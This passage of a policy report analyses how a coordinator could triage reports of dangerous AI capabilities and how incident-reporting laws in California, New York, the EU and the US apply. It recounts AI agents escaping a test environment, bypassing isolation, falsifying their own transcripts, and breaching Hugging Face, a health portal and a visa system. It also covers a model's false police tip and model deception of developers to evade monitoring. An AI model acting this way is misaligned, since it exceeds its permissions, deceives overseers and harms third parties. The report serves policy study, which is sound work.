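These inputs can combine in 72 ways, too many for a table that people will use under pressure. CISA had a similar problem and merged two of its inputs into "mission and well-being". Here, ease of use, availability and time can be merged into **exposure**. Exposure is "now" if the model is public and the capability is easy to use. Otherwise it is "soon" if others will probably have the capability within six months, and "later" if they will not. That leaves 27 combinations:

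| Severity | Exposure | Claimed | Documented | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Later | Track | Track | Track |
| Limited | Soon | Track | Track | Track* |
| Limited | Now | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Serious | Later | Track | Track* | Track* |
| Serious | Soon | Track* | Track* | Attend |
| Serious | Now | Track* | Attend | Act |
| Extreme | Later | Track* | Track* | Attend |
| Extreme | Soon | Track* | Attend | Act |
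| Extreme | Now | Attend | Act | Act |

The outcomes keep CISA's names but need new instructions. For Track, the coordinator files the report and reopens it if something changes. For Track*, the coordinator also reviews the report every month and before any release of the model. For Attend, a senior analyst starts checking the finding, and the lead agency hears about it within a week. For Act, the lead agency convenes its working group within a day, and defenders start preparing while the tests continue.

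A report can reach Act even if no attack has happened. A report on Claude Mythos Preview would have done so once an outside body had confirmed the model's abilities. Exposure was "soon" because a rival was finalising a similar model, and severity was "extreme" because millions of people rely on the software Mythos could attack.

Defenders may want to weigh the same facts differently. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises organisations to keep SSVC's inputs and definitions as they are and customise other parts of the tree. A banking regulator could then set its own outcomes for each row and still exchange ratings with a health agency. A new coordinator could also start with fewer inputs. *An Acuity Ramp in Action*, part of the SSVC documentation, describes an organisation that starts with one yes-or-no question and adds inputs as its staff learn to collect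 the information. For capabilities, the first question might be whether misuse could plausibly kill people.

### The Model B report

The university team's invented report on Model B, which completed 14 of 20 intrusion exercises, gives the coordinator most of what it needs. The model is public and the work took three weeks and about $900, so the capability is easy to use and exposure is "now". The evidence is documented but not confirmed, because nobody outside the team has repeated the tests. Severity is harder to judge because the practice network had no active defenders, but many small clinics have nobody watching their networks either, so a reasonable analyst would choose "serious". With these ratings, the outcome is Attend.

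If the developer had found the same ability in a model it did not plan to release for several months, with all else equal, exposure would be "soon" or "later", and the outcome would drop to Track*. The coordinator would review the case before release instead of starting to check it immediately.

The coordinator can reach both results without knowing when rivals will catch up. This matters because CISA's guide has no "unknown" option. Its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA admits this requires reliable historical evidence, and there is very little for AI capabilities. A better method is to try each possible value of a missing input and see whether the outcome changes. The coordinator can then investigate the inputs that change the outcome first and leave the rest for later. For Model B, the severity rating matters most, since "limited" would give Track*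 and "extreme" would give Act.

### How many reports 15 people can handle

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle the 100 to 1,000 reports they expected. They adapted CISA's budget for vulnerability management, and the total includes technology, outreach and training. To estimate the number of reports, they assumed that each leading company would test for several capabilities roughly every quarter, and that whistleblowers and independent finders would submit more.

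If each person works 1,700 hours a year, the office has 25,500 hours:

| Reports a year | Hours per report | Budget per report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 255 | $80,000 |
| 1,000 | about 25 | $8,000 |
| 10,000 | about 2.5 | $800 |

These are upper limits, because staff also need time for training and for keeping in touch with companies and agencies. If repeating the Model B tests takes one person three weeks, or 120 hours, the office could repeat every finding at the lowest number of reports. At 1,000 reports it would have to choose about one in five to repeat, and at 10,000 it would barely have time to read the logs.

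So the office has to screen reports first, and most of those it flags will be false alarms. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 reports are serious. Screening catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of the 20 serious reports, it flags 18. Of the other 980, it flags 98. The office now has 116 flagged reports, of which 18, or about 16%, are real. In general, if *s* is the share of reports that are serious, *d* the share of those that screening detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged reports that are real is

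*sd* ÷ [*sd* + *f*(1 − *s*)].

With so few serious reports, reducing false alarms saves far more work than slightly raising the detection rate. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would leave 67 flagged reports, 27% of them serious. Raising detection from 90% to 95% would find one more serious report and barely change the share of flagged reports that are serious. But that extra report might be the most important one, so the office should not judge its screening by workload alone.

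A second check can also miss serious reports. If another analyst screened the 116 reports with the same accuracy, about 26 would remain, and 16 of them would be serious. The office would have much less work, but it would have missed four serious reports instead of two.

At 1,000 reports a year, the system is manageable. A two-hour first reading of each would take 2,000 hours and leave about 200 hours for each of the 116 flagged reports. At 10,000, the first reading alone would take 20,000 hours, leaving less than five hours for each of the 1,160 flagged reports. If the additional reports were all harmless, the 1,016 flagged reports would include only the same 18 real ones, or one in 56.

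All of these rates are invented. Nobody has yet run a capability reporting system for long enough to measure them.

### When defenders cannot keep up

Even perfect screening would not help if defenders had no time to act. Project Glasswing shows how quickly they can fall behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has sent, or plans to send, to the maintainers of open-source software. In November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, relays a breakdown by the security firm VulnCheck:

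| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the distinct flaws they had received. That figure is probably too low. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same work lists 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and that only 217 of them have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

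The trend is also worrying. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and presents the comparison as harshly as it can. Patches take time, so some fixes may still come, but a few more would not close a gap of that size.

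Anthropic's reviewers fell behind before the maintainers did. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and that people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, an increase of nearly 9,000, but outside firms had reviewed 6,376, only a few hundred more than before.

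These are reports of software flaws, and a coordinator would receive far fewer capability reports. But one capability report can lead to thousands of flaw reports, as the one on Mythos Preview would have done. Before sending a warning, the coordinator should find out how much work the defenders can take on and what they should do first. Anthropic already does some of this. According to its *About this dashboard*, its teams consider both a finding's severity and how many reports the maintainer already has.

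### Checking a finding

If reviewers fall behind and pass reports on unchecked, maintainers have to do the checking, and they may have even less time for it. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. According to Poireault, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

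Outside firms had meanwhile judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. The two results are compatible because the 94.2% covers only reviewed findings. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so a valid finding may give a defender nothing useful to do.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison, and 120 findings are easier to check than 38,000, but the result suggests careful checking saves defenders time.

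A coordinator can check a capability report in stages and stop as soon as it has an answer:

1. An analyst reads the logs and telephones the finder. This takes an hour or two and exposes most misunderstandings.
2. Technical staff run the finder's own test again on the same version of the model. This can reveal mistakes in the setup and invented results.
3. Specialists write a new test of the same ability. This can reveal whether the model had seen the answers in training, or whether the finder's tools were tuned to one set of tasks.

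In the third stage, the coordinator would test Model B on new intrusion exercises. If the model completed about 70% of those too, the evidence rating would rise to "confirmed" and the outcome would change from Attend to Act. If it completed very few, the coordinator should send its logs to the university team before lowering the rating, since its own staff may have been less skilled at eliciting the ability.

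O'Brien and colleagues also want staff who can check whether a test really concerns biological weapons or hacking, as it appears to, so that the report goes to the right agency. If no agency is responsible for a finding, the coordinator would have to monitor the risk and organise the defence itself until it found a suitable agency.

Some warnings should not wait for confirmation. A report of an extreme capability in a public model is rated Act on documented evidence alone, because a three-week wait could do more harm than a false alarm.

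### Priority for known finders

O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving AI companies, contracted evaluators and recognised experts an electronic signature that automatically marks their reports as high priority. This would save time, because these finders will probably send a larger share of serious reports.

Suppose that known finders send 300 of the 1,000 reports, 15 of them serious, that newcomers send the other 700, 5 of them serious, and that screening works equally well on both groups. Of the 116 flagged reports, 42 come from known finders, and about one in three of those is serious. The other 74 come from newcomers, and only about one in 16 of those is serious. An overworked coordinator would be inclined to check the 42 and leave the rest for later. That would cut the work by about two-thirds but miss a quarter of the serious findings.

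Those findings may also be the hardest to get elsewhere. A newcomer might be the only person who has tried a model on hospital equipment or in a less common language. Two evaluators testing the same unreleased model, by contrast, are likely to notice the same things. Companies also have an interest in how their own results look, even in signed reports.

The signature should therefore affect how soon the coordinator reads a report, but not how strong it judges the evidence to be. The coordinator could reserve a fifth of its reading time for reports from newcomers and give a signature to anyone with one confirmed finding. It could withdraw the signature if a finder's reports repeatedly fail the checks.

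### Feedback and disagreements about severity

A finder who hears nothing may assume that nobody is acting and go public. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to publish their response times partly for this reason. In cybersecurity, CERT/CC recommends that vendors tell others how they have prioritised a case when they accept or defer it.

A capability coordinator could acknowledge each report within one working day and, within ten, tell the finder the outcome and the values it chose for the five inputs. The finder could then correct mistakes, for example by pointing out that the model is already on sale in another country. The reply need not reveal what defenders are doing. If each reply takes half an hour to write, 1,000 would take 500 hours, about 2% of the office's time.

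Finders and the people who must respond often disagree about severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of Glasswing's flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. With capabilities, the developer will usually argue for a lower rating, because a high one could delay a product. According to CERT/CC, an outside coordinator can help resolve disputes.

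With five separate inputs, the parties can identify which one they disagree about. Model B's developer might accept all the test results but argue that the severity is only "limited" because real companies watch their networks. The coordinator would then need people who know how clinics and small firms actually protect themselves, since repeating the exercises would not settle the question. It could ask two such specialists, with no ties to the developer or the university, to decide within five working days, and ask a third if they disagreed. If the dispute were about whether the model completed 14 exercises, the coordinator would send it to the technical staff instead.

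During the appeal, the higher rating should stand if the evidence is at least documented, because defenders lose little by preparing for a week and then stopping. This rule encourages finders to exaggerate, so a developer should not have to withdraw a model because of a provisional rating alone.

Appeals also have to take little effort. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, lets users request a new analysis of a flaw by email, according to The Hacker News (2026). A capability coordinator could also accept appeals by email and examine only those that would change the outcome. If a developer wanted a rating of "hard" instead of "easy" but the report would stay at Track* either way, the coordinator could record the objection and close the case.

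### Signs that triage is failing

The same database has been overloaded. NIST used to try to analyse every publicly listed flaw and add details such as a severity score. MeriTalk reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST could not keep up even though it analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would add details only to flaws that meet certain criteria. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, as saying that the backlog kept growing. NIST moved most of its older unanalysed flaws into a "Not Scheduled" category.

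A rising number of reports is not itself a sign of failure. At a conference in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security argued that larger totals partly reflect people getting better at finding and documenting flaws, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). A coordinator should look instead at what happens to the reports:

- The oldest unread report gets older every month.
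- Staff pass on a growing share of reports without checking them.
- Most reports receive the same rating, so the ratings no longer help anyone choose.
- Duplicates increase faster than completed responses. In the Glasswing ledger they rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in eight weeks, which VulnCheck attributes to findings waiting so long that someone else discovers them.
- Reports marked Attend or Act go weeks without a defender taking them on.
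- Finders publish before they receive an answer, or experienced finders stop reporting.

The hardest failure to notice is a serious report that the coordinator marked Track. Rereading a random sample is unlikely to find it. In the example with 1,000 reports, screening missed 2 serious ones among the 884 it did not flag, and a random sample of 50 would have an 11% chance of including at least one of them. The coordinator would do better to search its old reports whenever an attack occurs or another report describes a similar ability. If the search finds an earlier warning, staff can see which of the five inputs they got wrong.

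## What companies must report and what protects them when they do

O'Brien and colleagues expected most capability reports to come from five to ten AI companies. A coordinator will therefore learn little unless those companies must report or can do so without harming themselves. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have reporting laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require companies to report incidents, but none requires them to report a dangerous capability as soon as they find it. Each law also calls for risk assessments, in which such a capability may appear.

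### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
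- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
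- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) adopts the same four categories almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) judge that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the states' definition.

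The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that legislators wrote the definition of that term for AI systems with a specific purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, provides some of the missing detail.

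| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" on the EU market |
| What triggers a report | The four critical safety incidents | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
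| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to other agencies | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets, and may share some information with foreign regulators |
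| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Capability without an incident | No immediate report; regular summaries of internal-use risks | The same | No incident report; risk reports under the Code |

Both states also require companies to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

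The state duties apply to every developer above the computing threshold, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to those with annual revenue over $500 million. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

New York's deadline starts at a better point than California's. It begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if managers have not formally concluded that one has. But neither deadline helps if the developer does not notice the incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit that started on detection could have shortened that delay by only a few days. LawAI recommends that California also require reasonable procedures for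 detecting incidents.

The reports can be very short. Both states ask for the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can choose to send a fuller version later. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

### A capability that has caused no incident

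Suppose a developer discovers during testing that its new model can take over hospital networks. Nobody has been hurt, so neither state's incident rules apply. If the company is large, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models. This duty covers the danger that the model or an employee misuses the capability inside the company, but not the danger that a customer later uses it to attack a hospital.

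The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer specifies in California but the office must agree to in New York. Even three months is slow. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic had sent a summary the day before, the next might not have been due until late May, more than six weeks after the company announced the model. Another weakness, LawAI notes, is that a company has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to make, so it can tell the state less by examining its models less thoroughly.

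Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they release a model. The summaries do cover risks from customers, but one published on release day gives defenders no head start over attackers.

The EU's Code comes closer to requiring capability reports, since it expects signatories to report evaluation results for a "fully elicited" model. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the Code and both state laws also call for reports on internal use, so one document could serve all three authorities. But an official might not recognise an urgent warning inside a long safety document. Companies write these reports to show that they manage their risks well, so they have little reason to put the most alarming result on the first page.

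LawAI has proposed a stronger duty for California, where an executive order has directed state agencies to recommend amendments. Large developers would report quarterly on each type of catastrophic risk. They would also have to disclose any finding that a model was already capable enough to create such a risk, or probably soon would be. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, they would have 24 hours to tell the state. This would be close to a real capability-reporting duty, and the 24-hour update would address the problem of slow reporting schedules. But "substantially" is open to dispute, and the state would need staff who could act on the warning.

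*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, defends the law's general approach. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and lets officials check it. The study treats the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. Companies still disclose too little evidence about capabilities, and disclose it too late, for this approach to work well.

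### Testing the EU rules on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents bypassed the measures meant to isolate them from one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI published a report, allowed an outside investigation and notified the AI Office.

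OpenAI may not have had to tell any authority about the break-in. California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody had died or been injured. The law also might not have covered the internal model that did most of the damage. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not said whether this one was.

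LawAI found the EU definition hard to apply to the break-in. The break-in harmed nobody's health, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious infringement of fundamental rights. The remaining category is serious harm to property, which here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The wording of the Act alone therefore probably did not require a report.

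The Commission's guidelines offer a way round this problem. They count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. LawAI argues that this wording must cover attacks *by* models as well as attacks *on* them, because a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker. The Code supports this reading, since signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model directly or indirectly led to it.

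Neither document is binding. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but a court could disagree with them. LawAI's reading fits the purpose of the rules better than the narrow reading, but a company's lawyer could still defend the narrow one, because "related to the model" is an odd way to describe damage to somebody else's servers.

The Act covers models on the EU market, so it might not have applied to the attack if OpenAI had used only its internal model, which it did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Since an indirect contribution is enough, Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part.

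Two other cases suggest that companies use this room for interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it reported that breach to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

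LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing reports. Staff may also not have recognised the incidents as serious, or the company may have wanted to finish investigating first, as it did in the Australian case. Three incidents at one developer are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply. But clearer wording would help whichever apply, because employees are more likely to recognise and report something that the rules plainly describe.

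A company that reports an incident may still face an investigation. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened one. This may be justified, since a poor report should not give a company immunity. But other developers will notice that OpenAI was investigated after reporting something it may not have had to report.

Even on LawAI's broad reading, the EU duty began only once the agents had broken into something. LawAI wants the AI Office to extend the duty to any material increase in the risks the Code lists, such as biological weapons and loss of control. That would cover some capabilities before anyone misused them. GovAI more modestly proposes requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

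Britain may also make AI incident reporting mandatory. The House of Commons business committee proposed this in *Guardrails for growth* in November 2026, but it can only make recommendations. A duty limited to incidents would also leave the same gap for capabilities as the American and European laws.

### The US federal government in 2026

In 2026, the federal government first sought early access to AI models, then turned to threats, and then to incentives. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order gave the responsible departments 60 days, according to the text published by CNAS (2026), a security think tank. Early access is the closest federal equivalent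 to capability reporting, because officials who test a model can discover what it does without waiting for the developer to tell them.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the framework works. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the framework on schedule but did not disclose the contents or the reviewers. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even the companies that helped draft it were largely relying on memory. The framework contained no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the one at Hugging Face.

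In late September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on safety controls and audits. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The October warning followed an incident at Anthropic. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported the incident itself. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) identifies it as the reason for the first action by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told all AI companies that they must report and remedy such incidents. According to Aydogan, it called this a national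 security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department, got the job of building a reporting system to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for developers. These define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses. This definition is far better than the states' because it depends on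 what the model did and can apply before anyone has died.

In November the task force changed its approach and advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly worried that existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software company, and its blog post is not a strong source. It dates the advice to 14 November, a Saturday, but also refers to a Thursday meeting. A Newsroom America listing offers some support for the main point, as it mentions that the think tank CSIS had covered the task force's recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. The exact terms are uncertain, as is which agencies agreed to follow the advice.

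On 3 December, the task force and the six companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a Semafor report that describes the accord as nonbinding, which would make the deadlines nonbinding too.

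Of all these steps, only the June order is legally binding, and it binds federal agencies rather than developers. Officials called incident reporting mandatory in October, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out. Ignoring the warning would still be risky, because the government can hurt a company in other ways. In June, for example, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. This kind of threat may prompt reports from companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House, but it doesn't specify what they should report or how officials will use the information.

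### Why a company may say nothing

Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use as evidence. Capability reports carry a particular risk because the company writes them before any harm occurs. If a developer reports in March that its model can break into clinics' networks, and a criminal uses the model to break into one clinic's network in June, the clinic's lawyers would have a dated document showing that the developer foresaw such an attack.

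Staying silent protects the company less than this suggests, because a court can order it to hand over test results, internal messages and meeting notes that also show what it knew. A company that knew of a danger and warned nobody may look worse to a jury than one that told the government. But a lawyer who advises against reporting may not weigh these risks fairly, because people will blame the report if the company files one and then loses a lawsuit.

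California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Hugging Face had been attacked and could have disclosed it even if OpenAI had not, so the lawsuit should not be attributed to OpenAI's openness. A developer's decision to report matters more when only the developer knows about the capability.

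*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the federal government has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, still favours companies because it covers people who intentionally gain unauthorised access, and intent is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. LawAI thinks prosecutors should test the law against developers anyway, and that Congress should extend it to developers who recklessly let their agents break into systems. This would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would also make it riskier for them to report honestly what their agents can do, unless Congress protected such reports at the same time.

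Companies also have to consider who will read their reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also one of the four leaders of the task force that wants companies to report. Unless the rules separate his two roles, a company that warns the task force is also informing the head of an agency that is investigating it.

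Export controls can hurt a company even more, because officials could respond to its report by forcing it to withdraw its best product. Reports may also reveal trade secrets. Both state laws keep reports from the public but allow officials to share them with other agencies. Finally, a report that becomes public can frighten customers and investors, while a competitor that has the same capability but doesn't report it loses nothing.

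The state penalties are too small to outweigh these costs. If *p* is the chance that the state finds out, *F* the fine and *C* what the company expects to lose by reporting, then silence is cheaper whenever *pF* is less than *C*. Even if discovery were certain, a $1 million fine would deter silence only when reporting costs less than $1 million. A company that has just reached the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, so a day's delay could cost it more than the fine. The EU's maximum suits large companies better, since 3% of $50 billion in annual turnover is $1.5 billion.

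This calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if it is caught hiding something, which may matter more to its managers than any fine. It also leaves out employees and managers who want to warn people. But neither is a reason to keep the fine so low.

### Limiting how officials and courts can use a report

Legislators could encourage reporting by increasing the penalties for silence or by making it less risky to report. Higher fines work only if the state has a fair chance of discovering what a company left out, and capabilities are much easier to hide than attacks with victims. Fines also can't be used where reporting is voluntary. Protecting those who report is therefore more important for capabilities than for most incidents.

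The weakest protection is already in the EU's Code, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator can still use every fact in the report. A stronger rule would stop agencies and courts from using the report itself as evidence against the company, but they could still rely on other evidence of the same facts. The strongest would give the company immunity for the conduct it reports. LawAI cites aviation, where people who report can be protected from sanctions, and GovAI recommends pilot schemes for AI companies.

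LawAI also describes a softer option that needs no new law. The AI Office could announce that if a company reports all its incidents, the Office will treat it as acting in good faith and monitor it rather than punish it. The Office could do this quickly, but its next head could withdraw the announcement, so a company deciding whether to reveal its worst test result will want stronger protection.

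The November advice in the United States has a similar weakness. The task force was only advising agencies, which could ignore the advice without breaking a promise to any company. Emergent calls the result a safe harbour, which is too generous because advice to federal agencies cannot stop California's attorney general, a foreign regulator or a hospital from suing. The advice also lasts only 12 months unless agencies extend it. A company that reports in month eleven needs to know whether officials can use the report in month thirteen, so protection should depend on the date of the report and not expire afterwards.

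### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

US law already has a detailed model for protecting companies that share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. For this protection to cover electronic sharing with the federal government, companies generally have to use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security.

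The 2015 Act also deals with several of the other fears. Information a company shares is exempt from public-records requests, and sharing it does not waive trade-secret protection. Agencies may not use it to regulate the sender's lawful activities, including through enforcement action, although they may use it to inform new rules on cyber threats. Prosecutors can still use the information to prosecute certain serious crimes.

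It would cover only some capability reports. Threat indicators include software vulnerabilities, ways to exploit them and signs of malicious activity. If a model found an unknown flaw in a mail server, a description of the flaw would qualify. The main finding in the Model B example, that the model completed 14 of 20 exercises, might not qualify because it describes no particular threat. The tools and logs are more likely to qualify because they show methods of attack. A finding about pathogens would not qualify. Congress could fix this by adding evidence of dangerous AI capabilities to the list, with a definition broad enough to include biology.

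The Act has also lapsed repeatedly, and Congress has renewed it only temporarily, the law firm Goodwin (2026) wrote in April. Companies therefore have to check that the Act is in force on the day they share something, and cannot count on its protection during a gap. This is a poor basis for a reporting system that companies are supposed to trust for years. A new law for capability reports should have no expiry date, or at least guarantee that reports sent while it was in force stay protected.

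### Sharing between competitors

If one developer finds a dangerous capability, its competitors may be close to the same result and should test for it. Antitrust law makes companies' lawyers nervous about sharing such findings with competitors. Exchanging safety results is not illegal in itself, but regular private talks about unreleased models could help competitors coordinate release dates or agree not to compete in some area. An agreement to delay a product would be riskier still, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

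The 2015 Act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or help each other prevent and investigate cyber threats. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging plans for future competition. A safe harbour for capability reports could work the same way. It would let developers tell each other what a model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards worked, but not discuss prices, customers or launch plans.

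A coordinator needs a model's release date to judge how urgent a report is, but the developer may want to keep that date from competitors. The developer can give the date to the coordinator, which would remove it before warning competitors. The competitors would learn that a model can now break into a certain kind of network, and could test their own models without learning the release date.

A coordinator between companies also reduces the chance that an antitrust safe harbour shields a cartel. The six companies that signed the White House accord are developing shared standards with the government, according to Emergent. Those standards could make every model safer, but they could also be expensive enough to keep smaller competitors out. A safe harbour that protected only the exchange of facts would leave regulators free to challenge the standards. If several developers needed to delay a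 release together, a public authority, not the companies, should make that decision and give its reasons.

### Does immunity reward negligence?

The main objection to protecting companies is that a careless one could save money on safeguards, report the resulting danger and escape the consequences. It might report every test result it has, so that the evidence is already protected if anyone sues. Its careful competitors would have paid for safeguards and gained nothing. Victims would lose compensation because of an arrangement between the company and the government.

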